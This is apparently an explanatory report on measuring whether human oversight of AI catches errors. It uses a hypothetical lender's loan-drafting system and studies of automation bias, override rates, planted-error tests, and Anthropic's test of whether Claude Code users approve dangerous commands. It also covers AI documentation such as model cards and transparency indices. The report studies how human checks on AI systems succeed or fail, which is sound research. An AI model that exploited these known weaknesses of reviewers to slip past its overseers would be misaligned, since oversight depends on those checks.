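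Requiring a written report for accountability can backfire. Sterz and colleagues expect that having to justify themselves will make some reviewers more attentive, but that others will let a doubtful output stand to avoid the report. The lender could require a short reason for approvals as well as rejections, so that agreeing is no longer easier, though this would use up more of the 600 hours. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study based on co-design workshops, says that designers can't keep out people with bad intentions but suggests that more satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

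According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. It is therefore unfair to blame an officer who lacks one of them for the errors she misses. People in that position seem to feel this too. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than those who had one.

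Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions but look beyond the individual reviewer. Monitoring works, in their account, if the relevant information is available and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention works if she is able to act and the action is feasible in the circumstances. They also divide oversight into layers:

- **Real-time:** the loan officer deletes an invented missed payment from one draft.
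- **Systemic:** the application developer sees that such inventions are common and changes the prompt.
- **Compliance:** a compliance officer decides whether the errors break the law and can have the system stopped.

The officer's correction helps one applicant. If the officer cannot tell the developer about the error, the same invention will turn up in other files, and another officer may miss it. Adding people does not necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues documented the hiring system with their own template, they found that two formally designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

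An assessor can reach different verdicts under the two accounts. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The lender could fix all three weaknesses in the table and still fail that test if its officers kept overlooking errors in the drafts. The four conditions are useful earlier, because an assessor can check them before the system has refused anyone.

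Most of the lender's weaknesses come from its own targets and staffing, which the provider doesn't control. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, reads Articles 14 and 26 together, because binding only the provider or only the deployer would defeat the purpose of oversight.

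### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that such conditions can make most human review effective. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An organisation can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Discretion lets reviewers overrule the algorithm, but the experiments he cites suggest that they usually do so in the wrong cases. "Meaningful" input is supposed to require that reviewers also understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Yet explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and training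 reduces over-reliance without eliminating it. Green thinks the task itself is partly at fault. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff, and then ask the staff to check the predictions.

Green also thinks that these policies do harm, because the promise of human review makes a flawed system look safe enough to use and gives its owners someone else to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the leaders and vendors who had put such a system into use were most responsible.

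Green's remedy is "institutional oversight", which places the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify in writing that it suits the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. Developers would test it with laypeople first and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the justification, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green would leave the decision mostly to the algorithm.

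Green wrote about governments, where a city council could ask for this evidence. A private lender's board or financial supervisor could ask for the same evidence, but the AI Act does not require a deployer to produce it.

### The replies, and what would decide between them

Defenders of human review answer that the evidence is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Better design may also help. Green accepts that people sometimes do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, and he calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question.

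The disagreement is partly about what "human oversight" means. Green uses the term for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. Gaube and colleagues also include the developer who studies trends and the compliance officer who can stop the system, so their position is closer to Green's institutional oversight.

Constantino uses Robodebt, an Australian scheme from 2016, to show what can happen without review. The scheme compared welfare payments with annual tax records and demanded money from people who could not prove it wrong. It miscalculated many debts, and a federal court ruled it unlawful in November 2019. Constantino thinks appropriate human oversight might have prevented some of the harm. Perhaps it would have, but the calculation method itself was faulty, so an official who used it to check individual debts would have confirmed the mistake. The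 case therefore supports human oversight in the broad sense more than the kind that Green criticises.

The lender could test Green's first claim on its own staff, using applications whose correct outcomes it already knows. It would compare the decisions of the system alone, the officers alone and the officers working with the system's drafts. The comparison with the system alone matters because reviewers also introduce errors. If the officers correct 200 of the system's 500 wrong recommendations but wrongly change 300 correct ones, the lender ends up with 600 wrong decisions instead of 500.

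Even a good result would not refute the claim that human review legitimises bad systems, because an unjust lending rule stays unjust even if reviewers catch every error. Testing that claim requires evidence about the organisation, such as whether it has ever rejected or withdrawn a system because its staff could not oversee it, and whether managers or loan officers took the blame when something went wrong.

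## Testing whether human review catches errors

The override rate, which is how often the lender's loan officers disagree with the system, is the easiest figure to collect. If they change 300 of the 10,000 recommendations in a month, the rate is 3%. This doesn't show whether the officers are paying attention, because an override that corrects an error counts the same as one that introduces an error. Better figures are scarce. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the technical literature measures hallucination and bias, while the governance literature does not measure oversight.

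### Two teams with the same override rate

Of the 10,000 recommendations, 500 are wrong and 9,500 are correct. The detection rate is the share of the 500 that the officers correct, and the false override rate is the share of the 9,500 that they wrongly change. An accurate team of officers and an erratic one could each change 300 recommendations.

| | Accurate team | Erratic team |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
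| Wrong recommendations corrected | 200 | 30 |
| Correct recommendations changed | 100 | 270 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 6% |
| False override rate | About 1% | About 2.8% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 400 | 740 |

Without review, the lender would make 500 wrong decisions. The accurate team reduces this to 400, but the erratic team raises it to 740, so the lender would make fewer errors by sending out the drafts unread than by having the erratic team review them. The false override rates look small in both columns only because correct recommendations are common, and each percentage point represents 95 applicants.

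The detection rate can also mislead when reported alone. A team that rejected every recommendation would have a detection rate of 100% but make 9,500 wrong decisions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection from a more demanding aim they call synergy, in which overseers correct bad outputs and leave good ones unchanged. Ideally, people and the system together then do better than either would alone. To test for synergy, an assessor needs both rates and the total number of wrong decisions.

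### Sensitivity and the reviewer's threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons reviewers might miss errors. They may be unable to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, or they may notice the difference but be reluctant to intervene.

Suppose every file arouses some degree of suspicion in the officer. Files with wrong recommendations arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. The officer changes a recommendation when her suspicion passes a certain threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that she cannot tell them apart at all. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, then:

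d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and shares below 50% become negative. For the accurate team, z(40%) is −0.253 and z(1.05%) is −2.307, so d′ is about 2.05. The erratic team has the same override rate, but its values are −1.555 and −1.905, so its d′ is about 0.35, which indicates much lower ability.

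Managers can change the threshold by giving an instruction. Suppose the lender tells the accurate team to be more suspicious, and the officers lower their threshold from 2.31 to 1.5 standard deviations above the average for correct files. Their sensitivity stays the same. They now correct about 354 wrong recommendations instead of 200, but they also change about 635 correct ones instead of 100, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 400 to about 780. Lowering the threshold makes sense only if missing an error is more than about three and a half times as bad as introducing one, which might be true if the errors are loans that ruin people.

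No memo would help the erratic team. With a d′ of 0.35 and errors this rare, the lender gets the fewest wrong decisions if the officers accept almost every recommendation. The officers would need something that raises their sensitivity, such as better access to the credit report or more than 3.6 minutes per file.

The bell curves are an assumption, and a single d′ can hide differences in how well an officer detects each type of error. An officer may spot every arithmetic mistake but never notice an invented missed payment, so a lender with enough data should calculate d′ separately for each type.

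### Whether advice changes the reviewer's mind

Psychologists and computer scientists study a related question, which they call "appropriate reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts the usual definitions from earlier work, in which over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. By these definitions, the accurate team over-relies on 60% of the wrong recommendations and the erratic team on 94%.

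These rates don't show whether the advice influenced anyone. An officer who signs a wrong refusal may have followed the draft, or she may have made the same mistake on her own. To find out, a researcher asks people to decide first, shows them the advice and lets them decide again. This makes two further measures possible:

- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the person was at first wrong and the system was right, the share in which the person switched to the system's answer.
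- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the person was at first right and the system was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Human review can be tested by measuring how often reviewers adopt a system's correct answer when their own was wrong, and how often they keep their own correct answer when the system is wrong. Both rates should be close to 100%. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured them with 46 physicians in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources and could revise their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians adopted the model's correct answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong (64.3%), and kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the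 model was wrong (64.6%).

In the dermatology study, participants gave up a correct answer 17 times, which is 35% of the 48 occasions on which this could have happened but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. Figures for automation bias are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, reports a rate of about 7%, because wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments. That rate is a share of all assessments, so the comparable dermatology figure is 2.3%, which is lower.

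Reviewers can also seem reliable because the system they review is rarely wrong. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the model's prediction in only 0.6% of observations. But the model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 observations, so they had few chances to be misled. By the trial's strictest definition, adopting a wrong prediction caused harm 12 times, which is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the model was wrong.

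The lender cannot calculate either reliance measure from its log, because its officers see the draft before they form a view. It would have to run a separate test. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide in steps and 20 used novices, and few workplaces resemble these conditions. Raees and Papangelis also concluded that researchers have not yet agreed on common measures.

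### How much of the decision is the reviewer's

Even an excellent reviewer may have little effect on the outcome if the system is nearly always right. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure a person's causal share in a system's decisions. It uses entropy, the measure of spread that also served to compare a model's repeated answers. In its simplest form, for a system that makes a recommendation and a person who decides, the formula is:

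Responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the final decision and Y is the system's recommendation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. The result is 0 if the recommendation determines the decision and 1 if the two are independent.

Suppose the lender's system recommends approval for 5,000 applicants and refusal for 5,000, and the officers reverse 150 of each. The final decisions are still split evenly, so their uncertainty, H(Z), is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision correctly 97% of the time, which leaves about 0.19 bits of uncertainty. The officers' responsibility is therefore about 0.19.

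This result is the same for the accurate team and the erratic team because the formula doesn't account for who was right. Officers who ignored the drafts and tossed a coin would score 1. A low score may simply mean that the system is good, since officers who corrected all 500 errors and changed nothing else would score only about 0.29 if the errors were evenly split between approvals and refusals.

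The measure is more useful as a check on what an organisation claims. If the lender states in its policy that "the loan officer makes the decision", a supervisor could ask how that fits with a score of 0.19. Douer and Meyer, whose main example is autonomous weapons, found that a person's share is often low even when the person has major functions. They therefore consider broad policies of keeping humans in the loop misleading. Their score is an average over many cases, so it does not divide the blame for one refusal. It also assumes that the system and the people keep behaving the same way, which stops being true when the provider changes the model.

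### Planting errors

Most of these calculations depend on knowing which recommendations were wrong, which the lender can only estimate.

One method is for the lender to add 100 invented applications, with drafts it knows are wrong, to a month's work and count how many the officers correct. If they correct 40, the detection rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 50%. To measure false overrides, the lender would also need to include invented applications with correct drafts.

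Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people catch dangerous commands in Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing and running software. In manual mode, the agent asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

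Anthropic published the test to support a product change that replaces most of these prompts with an automated check, so a poor human result was in its interest. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. The decline within sessions is probably the more useful finding for the lender, whose officers each see about 2,000 drafts a month.

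Planted errors can make reviewers seem better or worse at catching errors than they are. Obvious ones make them seem better, and the lender can plant only the kinds of error it has already thought of. Officers who learn of the test may read more carefully while it lasts. The lender also has to make sure that no planted file leads to a real letter or credit bureau entry.

### Second reviews and later outcomes

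In a blind second review, the lender draws 1,000 real files at random and gives them to officers who see neither the draft nor the earlier decision. When the second officer disagrees with the system's recommendation, either the officer or the system has presumably made a mistake.

When a second officer disagrees with the system, the officer may be the one who is wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the second officers misjudge 4% of files, whether the recommendation is right or wrong. They will disagree with 48 of the 50 wrong recommendations and also with 38 of the 950 correct ones. Counting every disagreement as a system error would give an error rate of 8.6% instead of 5%. A senior panel could settle the 86 disagreements, but it would never see the two wrong recommendations that the officers agreed with. If the officers and the system tend to misapply the same lending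 rule, there could be many more of these missed errors.

The method also takes a lot of time and gives only a rough estimate of the officers' own detection rate. At ten minutes a file, the 1,000 reviews take 167 hours, more than a quarter of the team's monthly capacity. They find only about 50 wrong recommendations. If the first officers had corrected 20 of those, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%.

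Later outcomes cost less to collect, since the lender will learn anyway which borrowers stop paying. But this takes months or years, and it covers only people who got a loan, so nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A default also doesn't prove that the recommendation was wrong, because a borrower who met every rule may lose her job. Outcomes can show whether the lending rules are any good, which neither planted errors nor second reviews can test. Successful appeals also reveal some errors, but only among people who complain.

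It might make sense for the lender to plant a few files throughout the year to track detection, and to run a blind second review once or twice a year to estimate the error rate.

### Automation bias among clinicians

Medical researchers have run many of the clearest experiments, usually by planting errors in the advice given to reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

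A short course does not seem to be enough to ensure that reviewers catch a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

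The 14 points are an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the loss on the three with flawed ones was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not test whether the course reduced the bias. Still, the results suggest the lender should not treat a record of AI-literacy training as evidence that its officers will catch errors.

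Reviewers may catch more errors if they are warned when a recommendation looks unreliable. In a 2026 trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, though the interval is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The method can also fail if all three models make the same error, because the physician then sees a green light for a wrong answer.

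In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice overturned pathology experts' correct judgements about equally often with and without a time limit, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. An assessor who counted only the overturned judgements would have concluded that time pressure did no harm.

Reviewers probably see errors more often in these trials than they would in practice. An error rate of three recommendations in six is ten times that of the lender's system. It is hard to say which way this distorts the results. Physicians who notice one error may check the next recommendation more carefully, whereas an officer who has just read nineteen sound drafts has little reason to distrust the twentieth.

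### Reviewers with biases of their own

In the experiment closest to the lender's situation, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

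The applicants were real people from an earlier stage, in which 528 members of the public had added up numbers against the clock and played a game where they could return borrowed money or keep it. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI system that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" system that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

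The warning did not make participants more sceptical. They were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Those who decided alone had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair system, while the generic system led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

Participants often overrode the system's advice, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time. An auditor who looked only at the override rate would have seen active oversight, but would have missed that participants earned no more than the people without AI.

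EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results show that oversight is insufficient, but whether it perpetuates discrimination is harder to judge, because the main comparison is between people with AI and people without it. The generic system might have discriminated even more on its own, in which case the reviewers reduced the harm without removing it.

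Incentives may explain part of the result. Most participants would have earned more by following either system completely than they did by making their own choices, so a professional who rejected discriminatory advice could expect to earn less. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer and that they would put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The lender's officers won't learn this either unless someone tells them the results of the planted files.

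### Whether explanations help

A common proposal is to show reviewers why the system recommends what it does. In most of the recent experiments, these explanations either made people agree with the system more often or made no difference, and they did little to help people spot its errors.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Explanations made participants follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Overall accuracy improved, but mainly because the system was right 75% of the time, so following it more often was likely to help. The lender's system is right 95% of the time, so an explanation that only made the lender's officers follow it more often would raise their average accuracy without making the 500 applicants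 any safer.

Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. These participants followed the advice more when the two conclusions agreed, even though Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. They did not become more careful when the conclusions conflicted.

Citations can have a similar effect. The dermatologists in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues judged whether each source supported the model's answer. When they thought none did, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported a wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed supported may also have been the most plausible. Trusting a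 supported answer was usually reasonable, since the model was right on 92.9% of questions for which most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. The danger for the lender is a draft that cites a real credit report for something the report does not contain.

How often an explanation misleads people may depend on its format and on who reads it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the system disagreed with a participant's first choice. With written explanations, people without AI experience accepted wrong suggestions 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group most often, at 59.0%. These figures are descriptive and don't come from a formal test, but they are a reason to try out explanations on the staff who will use them.

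Some evidence from fact-checking is more encouraging. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people were no more likely to accept wrong advice when an explanation extracted the relevant passages and described how they bore on the verdict than when there was no explanation. This shows only that the explanations did no harm, and the paper warns that selective quotation could be highly persuasive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also compared types of explanation, including one that described the system's uncertainty, and found no difference in over-reliance. Participants reported using the explanations somewhat less when the system was wrong (48.1% of the time) than when it was right (55.5%), and some spotted errors by noticing faulty logic.

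Practice alone may not teach people to disregard poor recommendations. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine described an experiment in which people did not learn to do so, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They argued that the AI Act should make tests of human oversight mandatory. Such tests would be more informative than requiring explanations, because a well-written explanation can still fail in all the ways described above.

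### Approvals and review times in practice

Apart from experiments, most of the available data are counts of approvals and overrides, which have the same weakness as the lender's 3%. In Poland, staff at public employment offices could change the category that a profiling system gave to an unemployed person, but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. This could mean that the profiles were excellent or that staff had no time to question them, and the count doesn't show which.

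Very short review times are good evidence that no individual review took place. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of the process, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Long review times are only weak evidence that a review took place, because the officer may have left the file open without reading it.

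The most detailed recent field data come from people who supervise coding agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this rate alone is compatible with careful review. It is worrying only when combined with the planted-error test, in which most people approved a clearly dangerous command. When the agent presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected 39% of the plans. They may take more care over one important choice than over dozens of small ones, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than for safety reasons.

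People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Newer users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. An assessor who tracked only one of these measures could therefore conclude that oversight was declining or improving, depending on which one they chose.

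People interrupt agents for reasons other than errors, so the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors they caught. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's model Claude classified the reasons, and the company could not inspect the underlying conversations because of privacy constraints. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may have been appropriate because there was less to correct, but Anthropic could say so only because it had measured success separately.

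## Documentation: how completeness and truth are checked

A supervisor who wants to know how the lender's officers review drafts will probably ask for documents before testing any of them. Documents are easy to request, and easy to score because an assessor can count the empty fields, but checking whether the filled fields are true takes much longer.

### The main documents

| Document | What it describes | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it could change |
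|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset: its origin, contents and gaps | The people who collected the data | Developers | Whether to train a model on the data |
| Model card | A model: its purpose, tests and limits | The model's developer | Other developers, buyers | Whether to use the model for a given task |
| System card | A model together with its safeguards, and the tests before release | The provider | Customers, researchers, regulators | Whether to deploy the system, and with what restrictions |
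| Impact assessment | The expected effects on people | The deployer | Managers, approving bodies | Whether to go ahead, and with what protections |
| Public register | The AI systems that an organisation or government uses | The organisations listed | The public, journalists, legislators | Whether to question or challenge a use |

Developers often use "model card" and "system card" interchangeably. The technical documentation described in the AI Act's Annex IV contains much of the same information, but it goes to authorities.

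A good datasheet would have helped the lender with its payslip reader, since nobody recorded who had collected the payslips used to train it. The lender would write only the impact assessment itself. It depends on its suppliers for the other documents, and they also want to sell it their products.

### What developers leave out of model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models uploaded to Hugging Face by October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched each card for keywords that indicated the standard sections.

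| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they made the model. They were much less likely to describe how well it worked or where it failed, which a lender choosing a model would most want to know.

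A section can be filled in without anyone having thought about it. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 contained standard text from automated model-building tools. These tools track emissions, so their text may well be more accurate than a developer's guess, but a keyword search does not distinguish between the two.

Later figures are hard to compare with these. In 2026, Erfan and colleagues found technical limitations documented for 16.7% of models, almost the same share, but they used a different tool and sample. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards, about six times the share in the table. Developers may now document more, but a close reading of 100 cards and a keyword search of 32,111 don't measure the same thing.

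Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding model cards affects downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They then compared the models' weekly downloads, from three weeks before the cards were added to three weeks after, with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the first batch of 26 models rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group, though Thanksgiving fell in the weeks after the cards were added and may have hidden an effect. Downloads of the second batch of 16 models rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

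The evidence that model cards increase downloads is mixed. Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card works, because an honest account of a model's limits should persuade some people not to use the model. Nobody measured whether people who read the cards chose more suitable models.

A low score can also mean that the assessor missed information published in other documents. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored the documentation of code-writing models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, with up to five points for each. Technical papers averaged 2.47, model cards 1.77 and dataset cards 1.58. Granite Code's score rose from 32 to 85 out of 100 when the assessment included referenced documents. A buyer who read only the starting document would have missed most of the information the developer had published.

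### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores everything a company has made public about its flagship model, wherever the information appears. A foundation model is a large general model that others build applications on. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects.

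The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten developers. The table uses the scores reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team searched public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | All the companies submitted reports |
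| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 companies submitted reports, and the team searched for the other 6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated since 2024, and in some cases it clearly has. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the 17-point fall does not measure the size of the decline, because the test changed too. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 55 were new and the team reworked the other 36. Some indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

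The index also partly measures how much work a company is willing to put into it. In 2024 the companies used their reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of that year's rise. Half as many companies submitted reports in 2025, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Every company could also respond to its first score, and these exchanges raised the final scores by an average of 9.7 points.

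The scoring seems fairly reliable. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases, compared with a little more than half expected by chance. Finding the information was harder. For the six companies without reports, an AI agent repeated the team's search. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed, and on 8 it missed information that the team had found. The team combined the results. In 2023, when people did all the searching, some companies may have lost points because nobody found the relevant pages.

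The range of scores shows that much of the secrecy is a choice. IBM scored 95, including every point for data, computing and other resources, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The lender could use such scores to choose a supplier that answers questions, but not to check the answers, because the method does not compare a company's disclosures with its systems.

### System cards and AI agents

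System cards for leading models have become very long. The one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 such cards. The average Hugging Face card in the study by Liang and colleagues had 191 words. At 250 words a minute, the lender's head of credit risk would need almost two hours to read the OpenAI card, and few of its pages would be about loans.

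Even a long document may not let outsiders repeat the tests. In the 2025 index, 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. Four reported risk evaluations when they released the model, and only IBM's were reproducible. None disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

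*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a format for reporting AI evaluations, warns that its completeness scores reflect how well an evaluation is reported, not how thorough it was. A supplier could test its model on 50 easy loan applications, describe the test perfectly and receive the highest score.

Documentation is thinner for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 items of information for each of 30 widely used agents. It found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries about safety (56%). Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself. The others may run on a model with a thorough system card, but testing how a model answers questions reveals little about what happens when an agent can send the lender's letters.

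Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they found no public information and "none" when they confirmed that a feature was absent. This makes the gaps easier to interpret, because a developer may have tested its agent and published nothing. They also gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Just under a quarter replied, and only four companies offered substantive comments.

*AGENT-O* (2026) scored 279 papers on healthcare agents and found an average completeness of 63.7 out of 100. Information on governance and safety was incomplete in 231 papers (82.8%), although 176 of these had some of it. Information on evaluation was incomplete in only 25.8% of papers. Researchers have to report results to get a paper published, but journals may not require them to say who can stop the agent.

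### What Canada's AI register leaves out

The Canadian government published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, which came from 42 federal organisations. Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and readers cannot tell from the register whether the others use no AI or have not reported it.

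| Feature | Share of the 409 systems |
|---|---|
| Intended for government employees | 86.3% |
| In development | 44% |
| In production | 39% |
| Developed in-house | 43.3% |
| Developed by outside vendors | 38.1% |
| Data sources not specified | 24.4% |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% |

These figures are useful. They show, for example, that the government relies heavily on a few vendors, with Microsoft alone behind 46 systems.

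Das and colleagues also examined how the entries represented the people who work with the systems, using ADMAPS, a framework that covers algorithmic decision-making, bureaucratic processes and human discretion. The first author coded the descriptions, and all four authors discussed and refined the codes. They did not calculate how often independent coders would agree, so their findings on omissions depend more on interpretation than the counts do. Other researchers can check these findings because the entries are public.

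The entries emphasise efficiency and technical capabilities. They rarely explain how staff learn to use a system, and many do not mention that it can make mistakes. Some describe the data only as "internal documents". One border agency tool, Fuzzy Search, helps flag high-risk travellers and goods and uses 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a traveller reading it could not tell whether a flag automatically leads to a search or whether an officer can ignore the flag.

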